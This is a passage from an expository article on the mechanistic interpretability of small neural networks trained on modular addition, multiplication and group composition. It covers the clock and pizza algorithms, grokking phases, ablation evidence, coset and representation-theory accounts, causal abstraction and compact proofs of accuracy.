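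A lead this small is enough to pick out the highest score, but it makes the right answer hardly more probable than the next-best answers. If the network needed a lead of 10 to be confident, it would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500, which would take very large weights.

The waves of different frequencies in this network correct one another. One of the frequencies is 14. Since 8 × 14 = 112, one short of 113, any two numbers 8 apart, such as 0 and 8, are next to each other on that frequency's circle. (The circle of eights that Power and colleagues drew for modulus 97 presumably reflects a similar frequency.) The wave of frequency 14 therefore gives 0.998 to answers that are wrong by 8, but the wave of frequency 35 gives them −0.990, so adding it rules them out. Answers wrong by 16 still get high values from both waves, 0.994 and 0.96, but the wave of frequency 52 is well below zero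 there and lowers their total.

The trained network uses five frequencies. If all five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring of the 112 wrong answers, those off by 16, would score about 2.6. That lead of about 2.4 is some 1,500 times the lead from a single wave, and multiplying the waves by 4 or 5 is enough to raise it to 10. Using all 56 frequencies would give the right answer 56 and every other answer −0.5, as in the example with seven numbers.

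### Where the multiplication happens

The embedding can supply the sines and cosines directly, since it can assign any vector to any number, and the output weights can do the scoring. It is harder to find where the network computes the products the identities require, such as cos(wa) cos(wb), because most of its operations only add.

Part of the answer is in the attention layer. The "=" position pays almost no attention to itself (0.1 to 0.4 per cent on average), so each head divides its attention between a and b. Suppose a head gives weight 0.5 + d to a and 0.5 − d to b, and copies cos(wa) from one and cos(wb) from the other. It then passes on

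0.5 [cos(wa) + cos(wb)] + d [cos(wa) − cos(wb)].

In the trained network, d also depends on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that in every head it is close to a multiple of cos(wa) − cos(wb), plus a similar term in sines, at a single frequency. This formula explains 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the heads' attention weights over all input pairs. So if we ignore the sines, the second part of the head's output is a multiple of [cos(wa) − cos(wb)]². Expanding the square gives −2 cos(wa) cos(wb), which is the kind of product used in the identities, plus cos²(wa) and cos²(wb), which the identities don't include.

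Only two of the four heads are useful for this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two both respond to frequency 42, but in opposite directions, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b. Their variations cancel, and together they pass on a steady copy of both numbers at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the signal.

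The feed-forward layer produces the remaining products. Its hidden units use the ReLU, which does not multiply, but because the function has a bend, ReLU(x + y) behaves partly like (x + y)², which includes the term 2xy. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency and their pairwise products explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the unit's activations. These 433 units divide by frequency into five groups, which in effect carry out the same calculation separately, and the output weights of each group contain only waves of that group's frequency. For example, the 44 units for frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through cos(wc) and sin(wc) for that frequency.

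### Evidence from weights and activations

After finding that the formulas fit, Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in each part of the network and checked whether the parts combine them as the identities require. They then replaced or removed parts to see whether the answers depended on those parts.

Applying the discrete Fourier transform to each of the embedding's 128 coordinates and combining the results gives one total per frequency. Only 6 of the 56 frequencies have a non-negligible total. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are its key frequencies. The attention weights and the hidden units' activations rise and fall in waves of the same frequencies.

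Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It shows how the network stores numbers but not how it adds them. The output map, the table of 113 × 512 weights that connects the hidden units to the logits, gives a more specific test. If the scoring formula is right, this table should be a combination of only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine over the possible answers for each of the five frequencies. These patterns do reproduce almost all of the table, and the part they leave out is less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole.

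Each pattern has its own set of 512 weights, one per hidden unit, which specifies a direction in the layer's activity. The output map multiplies the pattern by the amount of activity in that direction. According to the formula, the amounts should be cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues computed the actual amounts for all input pairs and broke them down into products of waves in a and waves in b. The table gives the two largest terms for the five cosine directions, and the share of variance that a single wave in a + b explains for both the cosine and sine directions.

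| Frequency | Weight on cos(wa) cos(wb) | Weight on sin(wa) sin(wb) | Variance explained, cosine direction | Variance explained, sine direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two weights in each row to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they very nearly are. This is strong evidence, because nothing else about the task forces them to match. In the sine directions, the two main weights agree almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence. Since a + b equals b + a, any network that treats its two inputs alike would give sin(wa) cos(wb) and cos(wa) sin(wb) the same weight. The mismatches in the table mean that a small wave in a − b is mixed in with the wave in a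 + b. At frequency 52, for example, the weights 60.5 and −65.5 amount to 63 times cos(w(a + b)) minus 2.5 times cos(w(a − b)).

Finally, the formula should reproduce the logits themselves. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.44 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues approximated them with a sum of five waves in a + b − c, fitting only the five weights α. With the best weights, the sum explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

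### Replacing and removing parts

A formula can closely fit a network's activity and still describe something that the network's answers don't depend on. Researchers can test for this with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the internal activity. Nanda and colleagues did several ablations and measured the loss after each one.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 units with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
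| Keep only the parts of the hidden units' activations that vary as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the hidden layer's activity in the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the hidden layer's activity in the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above 4.73, the loss from giving every answer the same probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm. So the network depends on the five waves and on little else in its hidden layer.

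More surprisingly, several replacements make the network better. When the sum of five waves replaces the real logits, the test loss falls from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5 per cent of the variance that the formula misses was therefore, on balance, lowering the network's confidence in the right answers. This would be hard to explain if the five waves were a by-product of some other method that computed the answers. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, though, because the network was already right on every pair and almost certain.

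The ablations on the logits test whether the answers rest on waves in a + b − c, but a network that produced the same waves by another route would also pass them. This matters because, as Quanta Magazine reports, a team at MIT later found networks that reach the answer by a different method, the pizza algorithm. The claim that this network multiplies sines and cosines rests more on the tests on the hidden units, the ten directions and the attention heads. In the heads, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights is curved, and the multiplication described above works cleanly only if that function is close to a straight line. When Nanda and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the function with a straight line, the loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

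The analysis also ignores a connection that carries information past the feed-forward layer. Removing that connection roughly triples or quadruples the loss, depending on the method, but the loss is so small to begin with that accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

The multiplication is also only approximate. Fuentes and colleagues tested it by moving the input points smoothly around the circles, to positions between the 113 used in training. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into a tiny circle of outputs. The trained network typically produced ellipses about twice as long as they were wide, and it produced mirror images at 1 to 21 per cent of the positions, depending on the frequency. The distortion was less than half of that in the untrained network. The identities therefore describe what the network does with the numbers it can receive, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance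 explained. They do not describe very well how the same layers would respond to a number such as 5.5, which the network never receives.

### How the method forms during training

Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies they found in the finished network to look for the rotation method in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two measures for this. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in the logits. It shows how well the rotation method would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized table should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five of them should hardly affect it, but a network that relied on rotations would do much worse.

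Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorizes. Its training loss and excluded loss both fall, which means it is getting the training pairs right without the key frequencies. The restricted loss and the test loss stay high.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is coming to depend on rotations even for pairs it had already memorized. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is a set of parts that together carry out some function.

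Test loss drops suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase called cleanup. The sum of the squared weights also drops sharply, and the embedding and output map become concentrated on a few frequencies. The rotation method already works by this phase, and weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers. On this account, test accuracy stays low for so long because the memorized part of the network produces bad logits for unseen pairs, which outweigh the good ones. When only the key frequencies are kept, the network does well on unseen pairs even before the memorized part is gone.

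The boundary between forming the circuit and cleaning up is less sharp on other measures. Fuentes and colleagues computed the share of the variation in the logits that the five key frequencies explain, using 500 saved copies from one training run. The share was 3 per cent at epoch 2,400, passed 10 per cent at about epoch 5,400 and reached 90 per cent only at about epoch 11,400. Test accuracy was 51 per cent at epoch 9,400. Some of the late rise in the share may come from the memorized part shrinking, which raises the share of what remains. Either way, the sudden jump in accuracy followed thousands of epochs of steady change inside the network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in networks without attention trained modulo 31. In all 20 runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent while the training loss varied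 by less than 8 per cent.

Grokking also depends on the training conditions, and a network can learn the Fourier method without it. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network handled unseen pairs as soon as it handled the training pairs, and it still used the Fourier method. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or some other pressure against complicated solutions, it memorized the training pairs and did not go on to generalize. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did not.

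Which key frequencies a network uses depends on its random starting weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design but different starting weights, and each used three or four key frequencies, mostly different from the original five. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In all four, a single wave in a + b explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variance in each direction that the output map uses. Removing the key frequencies from the networks' logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

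## Do all networks trained on such tasks learn the same method?

All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks used the rotation method, but they also had the same design, with an attention layer that can shift weight between the two inputs and does part of the multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and switched this ability off in some of them, so that attention always gave a and b equal weight. Those networks still learned the task, and their embeddings put the numbers on circles, but they combined the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues called the rotation method the clock algorithm and the new one the pizza algorithm.

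### Adding points instead of angles

An attention layer with constant weights can only add the two points it receives. The pizza algorithm uses half of that sum, which is the midpoint between the points. In the earlier example with modulus 7, at frequency 1, the number 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434), so their midpoint is (−0.562, −0.705). The midpoint lies inside the circle, at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of the answer, 2.

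The midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.623 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.901 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.223 |

Each of the seven answers has its own line, and the network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines cut the circle into 14 slices, which is why the method is called "Pizza".

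The feed-forward layer can double the angle with absolute values, which are easy to build from two ReLU units because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The trick is that |cos t| − |sin t| stays close to cos 2t for every angle t. From a midpoint (x, y), the layer can therefore compute

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

which are roughly the cosine and sine of the doubled angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 4 + 5 they come to −0.143 and 0.795. That point is at 100.2 degrees, slightly off the exact 102.9 but still closest to the number 2. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated version of this recipe, with more terms. The score for answer c is then approximately

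|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first part is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the inputs. The second part is the clock's score. In a pure clock, the right answer scores 1 for every pair, but in a pizza at frequency 1 it scores 0.901 for 4 + 5 and only 0.223 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle. With an even number of points, some pairs would be exactly opposite, and their midpoints would all be at the centre, so the midpoint could not distinguish one answer from another.

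Using several frequencies fixes this. At frequency 2, the numbers 3 and 6 are neighbours, so the factor rises to 0.901. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding of a trained pizza network to a single circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. A clock network reduced the same way also made mistakes, but they did not depend on a − b.

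### Telling a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements for classifying networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a network's score for a candidate answer responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b. For each embedding, the gradient is a vector that records how the score would change if each coordinate moved slightly. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over many input pairs and candidate answers. A network that only adds the embeddings responds identically to a change in either, so its gradient symmetricity is 1. A clock multiplies coordinates of a's embedding by coordinates of b's, so the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding.

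Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the difference almost completely determines the logit, as in the pizza method, and close to 1 if the difference does not help predict it.

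Zhong and colleagues' example of a pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while their example of a clock network had 33.36 per cent and 0.85. When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the better sign of a pizza and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out a clock.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the "attention rate", which sets the mix between constant attention (0) and ordinary attention (1). Networks mostly learned pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn clocks, perhaps because widening strengthens the feed-forward layer more than the attention layer. The researchers think networks near the boundary may use a clock at some frequencies and a pizza at others.

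All these comparisons leave out networks whose embeddings are not circles, which were the majority. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test is strict, so some of the rest may still be mostly circular. Others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

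A good fit between a formula and the logits is weak evidence for one method over the other. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from each circle, but the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on artificial logits generated directly from each formula. The clock's waves explained 81 per cent of the variance in the pizza logits, and the pizza's waves explained 81 per cent of the variance in the clock logits.

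Over all input differences, the pizza's extra factor averages 2/π, or 0.637, and its square averages 0.5. The closest clock replaces the varying factor with its average, which captures 0.637²/0.5 = 0.81 of the variance. So a researcher who tried only the clock formula on a pure pizza could report a fit of 81 per cent and be wrong about how the network combines its inputs. Nanda and colleagues' fit of 95 per cent is too high for a pure pizza, though a mixture of clock and pizza could reach it.

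Sager and colleagues tested whether the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights, affects which method a network learns. They trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31 under a range of rules. Adding the pizza's waves to the clock's never raised the variance explained by more than 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, and distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in every case. The networks clearly did not use the pizza method, although the clock's waves explained only 0.57 of the variance under the standard rule, less than they explain in an artificial pizza. The rule did affect how many units took part in the calculation. By one measure, it was the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer under the standard rule, and 254 when every unit received an equally strong learning signal.

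### Attempts to find one method behind both

Two papers from largely the same group at McGill University argue that the clock and pizza methods are more similar than Zhong and colleagues thought. Their arguments differ, and the later paper makes a stronger claim.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that clocks and pizzas compute their features differently. They compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. They argue that the shared method is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders on division by those factors determine the number. For the modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division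 by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10.

A set of numbers that share a remainder in this way is a coset. A prime modulus like 113 has no useful cosets, since its only factors are 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as numbers close together on the circle for a particular frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72 form an approximate coset around 56. A unit tuned to that frequency responds most strongly when the answer is in one such set. Units tuned to other frequencies respond to other sets, and the sets overlap at the right answer.

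Their theorem about how many frequencies are needed explains why a handful is enough. Suppose a network adds one unweighted clock wave for each of m frequencies chosen at random. Then the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.4. With a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. To test the logarithmic growth, McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks on moduli that ranged over several orders of magnitude, including primes and powers of two. The number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve very closely. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding were an exception, since they use every available frequency.

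The count of frequencies is a real prediction, but the claim that units respond only to approximate cosets is less informative than it sounds. A wave is positive on one arc of its circle and negative on the rest, so any unit whose input is a single wave is active on an arc, and an arc is an approximate coset by definition. The coset claim therefore rests mostly on the evidence that the units' inputs are single-frequency waves. That evidence supports a common description of the networks but does not show that they take the same steps to reach the answer.

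Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further. They claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice". They start from the finding that the input to a hidden unit, before the ReLU, is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at one frequency. Writing θ for the angle of each number, and φ and ψ for the shifts of the two waves, we can rewrite the input as a product:

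cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ) = 2 cos((θₐ − θ_b + φ − ψ)/2) cos((θₐ + θ_b + φ + ψ)/2).

If φ equals ψ in every unit, the factor that depends on a − b is the same throughout the group, so all the units have small inputs for the same pairs, which is the weakness of the pizza method. If the shifts are independent, different units have small inputs for different pairs, and the other units can compensate.

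Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that equal shifts arrange the group's inputs in a disc, which they identify with the pizza, and that independent shifts arrange them in a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the circle of a finished clock cannot appear before the hidden layer. They tested this modulo 59 on transformers with constant and ordinary attention, and on two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that receives them side by side. Across hundreds of trained networks, they recorded which input pair activated each hidden unit most. In both transformers, a was usually close to b in this pair, as expected if the shifts are equal. The two transformers had very similar distributions of these pairs, while the side-by-side network had a much more spread-out distribution and produced a torus.

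In the most telling test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks and examined the inputs to one frequency's group of hidden units in each. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc. So Zhong and colleagues' example of a clock had not finished adding the angles before its feed-forward layer, at least in the group examined.

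That result weakens the contrast between the two transformers but does not remove it. In the appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recompute Zhong's measures on all triples of inputs and answers instead of a random hundred. Gradient symmetricity still separates constant from ordinary attention strongly, with a discrepancy of 0.775, where 0 means identical distributions. Distance irrelevance separates them much less, at about 0.21. The researchers also find that some units in networks with ordinary attention receive a product term as well as the two added waves, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

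This fits Nanda and colleagues' network, which also split the multiplication between attention and the feed-forward layer. A transformer with ordinary attention seems to be mostly a pizza at the input to its feed-forward layer, with some clock mixed in, in amounts that vary between networks. The feed-forward networks of Sager and colleagues, which also receive their two inputs side by side, are further from the pizza than either transformer. Their distance irrelevance is high, as expected from units with independent shifts.

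All these networks represent numbers as waves at a few frequencies, and all produce scores that peak at the right answer. The same explanation of why the right answer scores highest therefore often works for all of them. But the networks differ in whether their scores depend on a − b, and we need to know this to predict which input pairs a damaged network will get wrong.

### Matrices or cosets?

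Addition on a clock is one example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs, with every combination reversible. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another, called S₅. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks trained to combine elements of other groups use a generalized version of the clock method.

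Group representations generalize the rotations used in clock addition. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For clock addition, these can be 2 × 2 rotation matrices, with one representation for each frequency w. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) times the inverse of ρ(c). The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. With rotations, the trace equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

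In S₅, the sign representation assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix whose trace is the number of objects the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. The standard score is therefore 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for a wrong one. The sign representation lowers the scores of the wrong answers that score 2, because they differ from the right one by a single swap.

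Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network had one hidden layer and used these two representations. Their traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. Removing the part of the hidden activity that carries ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues also examined networks trained on seven groups, with four starting points for each group and design, and concluded that all of them used the method.

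Chance partly determined which representations a network used. Among 50 networks trained on S₅ from different starting points, most used the sign and standard representations, but others used different representations or more of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. It is evidence against strong universality, in which networks trained alike would develop the same features and circuits.

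Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and on S₆, the shuffles of six objects, and reported a circuit based on cosets instead. In S₅, the 24 shuffles that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form a coset. A network can use cosets to find the answer without multiplying matrices. If b moves the object in place 1 to place 3, and a moves the object in place 3 to place 4, then doing b and then a moves the object in place 1 to place 4. That leaves 24 possible answers, and similar facts about the other places narrow them to one. Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening in the networks' activity.

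It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from the logits alone. Suppose a network uses cosets and gives each candidate answer one point for every object it moves to the correct place. The right answer gets five points, and one that differs by a single swap gets three. These totals equal the trace of the standard representation plus one, so a pure coset circuit would fit Chughtai and colleagues' formula for the logits perfectly. Telling the accounts apart requires finding out how the hidden units produce the logits, as with the clock and the pizza.

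Later work has moved towards combining the matrix and coset explanations. McCracken and colleagues say that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that every network uses the matrix method, and they treat cosets as a special case of their own approximate cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe a structure they call a ρ-set circuit, after the usual symbol for a representation. They test their explanation by using it to prove facts about the networks.

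He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that representations emerge in training for any finite group. They study a simplified network, trained on the complete table, whose hidden units square their input instead of applying the ReLU. Except for starting points with probability zero, each unit settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning one that does not split into smaller ones. The unit reduces each of the representation's matrices to one number by multiplying it by a fixed row on one side and a fixed column on the other.

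This theorem is compatible with the coset description. The shuffles that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form a coset. If we write 1 for shuffles in this coset and 0 for all others, these values equal a constant plus one such number read from the standard representation. A unit that detects this coset is therefore also tuned to the standard representation. For ReLU networks, it remains open whether the units together are better described as multiplying matrices or as intersecting cosets, and the answer may differ between networks.

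### Multiplication looks disordered until the numbers are in the right order

In modular multiplication, whether a recognizable function appeared depended on the description the researcher chose. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and applied the discrete Fourier transform to their embeddings. Addition produced a few strong frequencies, as usual, while multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines. They concluded that multiplication needs a representation unrelated to the one for addition.

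However, one of their experiments led them to suggest that the algorithm for addition might carry over to multiplication even though the representation did not. They froze the inner layers of a network that had already learned addition and trained only a new embedding and output layer on multiplication. When training examples were scarce, this network learned faster than one trained from scratch. Frozen embeddings from addition hindered learning.

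Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, explains how this could be. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single well-chosen number. Modulo 7 that number can be 3, whose powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, so the logarithm of 4 is 4 and that of 5 is 5. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the logarithms add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers in another order.

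Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. Nguyen then analysed it with the numbers in their usual order and in the order of their logarithms.

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

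The Gini coefficient is 0 when every frequency has the same weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all the weight. The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Because 112, unlike 113, has many factors, some of these waves do not distinguish all the numbers. The wave of frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, so it shows only whether a logarithm is even or odd. The even and odd logarithms are exact cosets of the kind that the Chinese remainder theorem uses. Only frequency 47 gives each of the 112 numbers its own position on the circle.

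A classical theorem about Gauss sums explains why the ordinary transform showed so little. When the cosine and sine of a wave in the logarithms are transformed in the usual order, their combined weight is exactly the same at every frequency from 1 to 56, so a single pure wave in one order is as spread out as possible in the other. Furuta and colleagues correctly observed that the network used every frequency, but this resulted from the order in which they had listed the numbers and did not show that the network's method was complicated.

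Nguyen's evidence is not yet as strong as Nanda and colleagues'. The paper reports the waves in the embedding and hidden units but no ablations, so it does not show that the answers depend on them. In follow-up runs, the pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113. For 113, it appeared from about 80 per cent of starting points, and the other networks remain unexplained. The network does not have to work out discrete logarithms, which is hard for large numbers, because its embedding can assign any vector to any number.

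A researcher who is free to reorder the numbers could, by trying enough orders, make almost any list of 112 different values look like a smooth wave. Nguyen's order is much less arbitrary because the task determines it, apart from the choice of the number whose powers one takes. Another valid choice would only exchange some frequencies for others, without spreading them out. The same order also works for the embedding and for hundreds of hidden units at once.

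For any task that combines elements of a group, representation theory supplies suitable waves or matrices in advance, so a researcher knows which description to try. Many tasks offer no such guide. Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on polynomials. For some, such as ab + b, the networks showed a mixture of the patterns for addition and multiplication. This expression equals (a + 1)b, so the logarithms of a + 1 and b might simplify it in the same way. For polynomials that do not factorize conveniently, they found no clear pattern, and the networks typically also failed to generalize. If a network did generalize on such a task but its frequencies still looked disordered, a researcher could not tell from the transform alone whether it contained no familiar function or contained one in an order nobody had tried.

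## How do researchers check that a network really computes the function they recognize?

A researcher who recognizes a function in a network's activity may still be wrong about how the network uses it. For example, the clock formula fits the logits of a network that uses the pizza algorithm fairly well. The four main ways to test a claim are to measure how well the function fits, remove the activity it describes, swap activity between inputs to see whether the answer changes as predicted, and use the proposed mechanism to prove something about the network's performance.

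### Fitting, removing and swapping

A function can closely fit a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that activity. Researchers can test whether it does by ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity and measuring how the network's output changes. But the activity can be necessary without computing the function they recognized. Setting it to zero may also put later layers in a state that no real input produces, which could cause some of the damage. Researchers therefore often replace the activity with its average, or with its value on another input.

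Researchers can make a more specific prediction when they swap activity between inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task from psychology in which each input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm would check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results.

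Suppose one input has a matching left pair and a mismatched right pair, and another has the reverse. The correct answer to both is no. If the network follows the algorithm, some part of its activity represents whether the left pair matches. A researcher can record that activity on the second input and insert it while the network processes the first. Both pairs now count as mismatched, so the network should answer yes, even though it answers no to each input on its own.

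Researchers repeat this with many inputs, and the share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. A theory called causal abstraction states the condition that the swaps test. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ a translation of the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω a matching translation of interventions, such as the swap above. Then H describes L if

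τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. In words, altering the network, running it and translating the result leads to the same state as translating the alteration and running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues report that in the networks trained on the matching task, no separate groups of units held the two results. They found the results only by rotating a hidden layer's activity, which means reading the results from weighted combinations of units. The translation τ therefore has to include some rearrangement of the network's activity.

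### Proving a bound from the mechanism

A proof can cover every input without running the network on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

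The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The answer forms at the last position in the sequence, but the number there barely affects this ratio. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

Running a network on every sequence establishes its exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works, but takes a great deal of arithmetic. Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to avoid most of that arithmetic. They proved that a network of this design is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original. This means checking combinations of three numbers instead of four.

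Checking only combinations of two requires using more of the mechanism. Since small numbers receive little attention, a researcher can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the network. The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
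| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | about 2 million | 34.9% |

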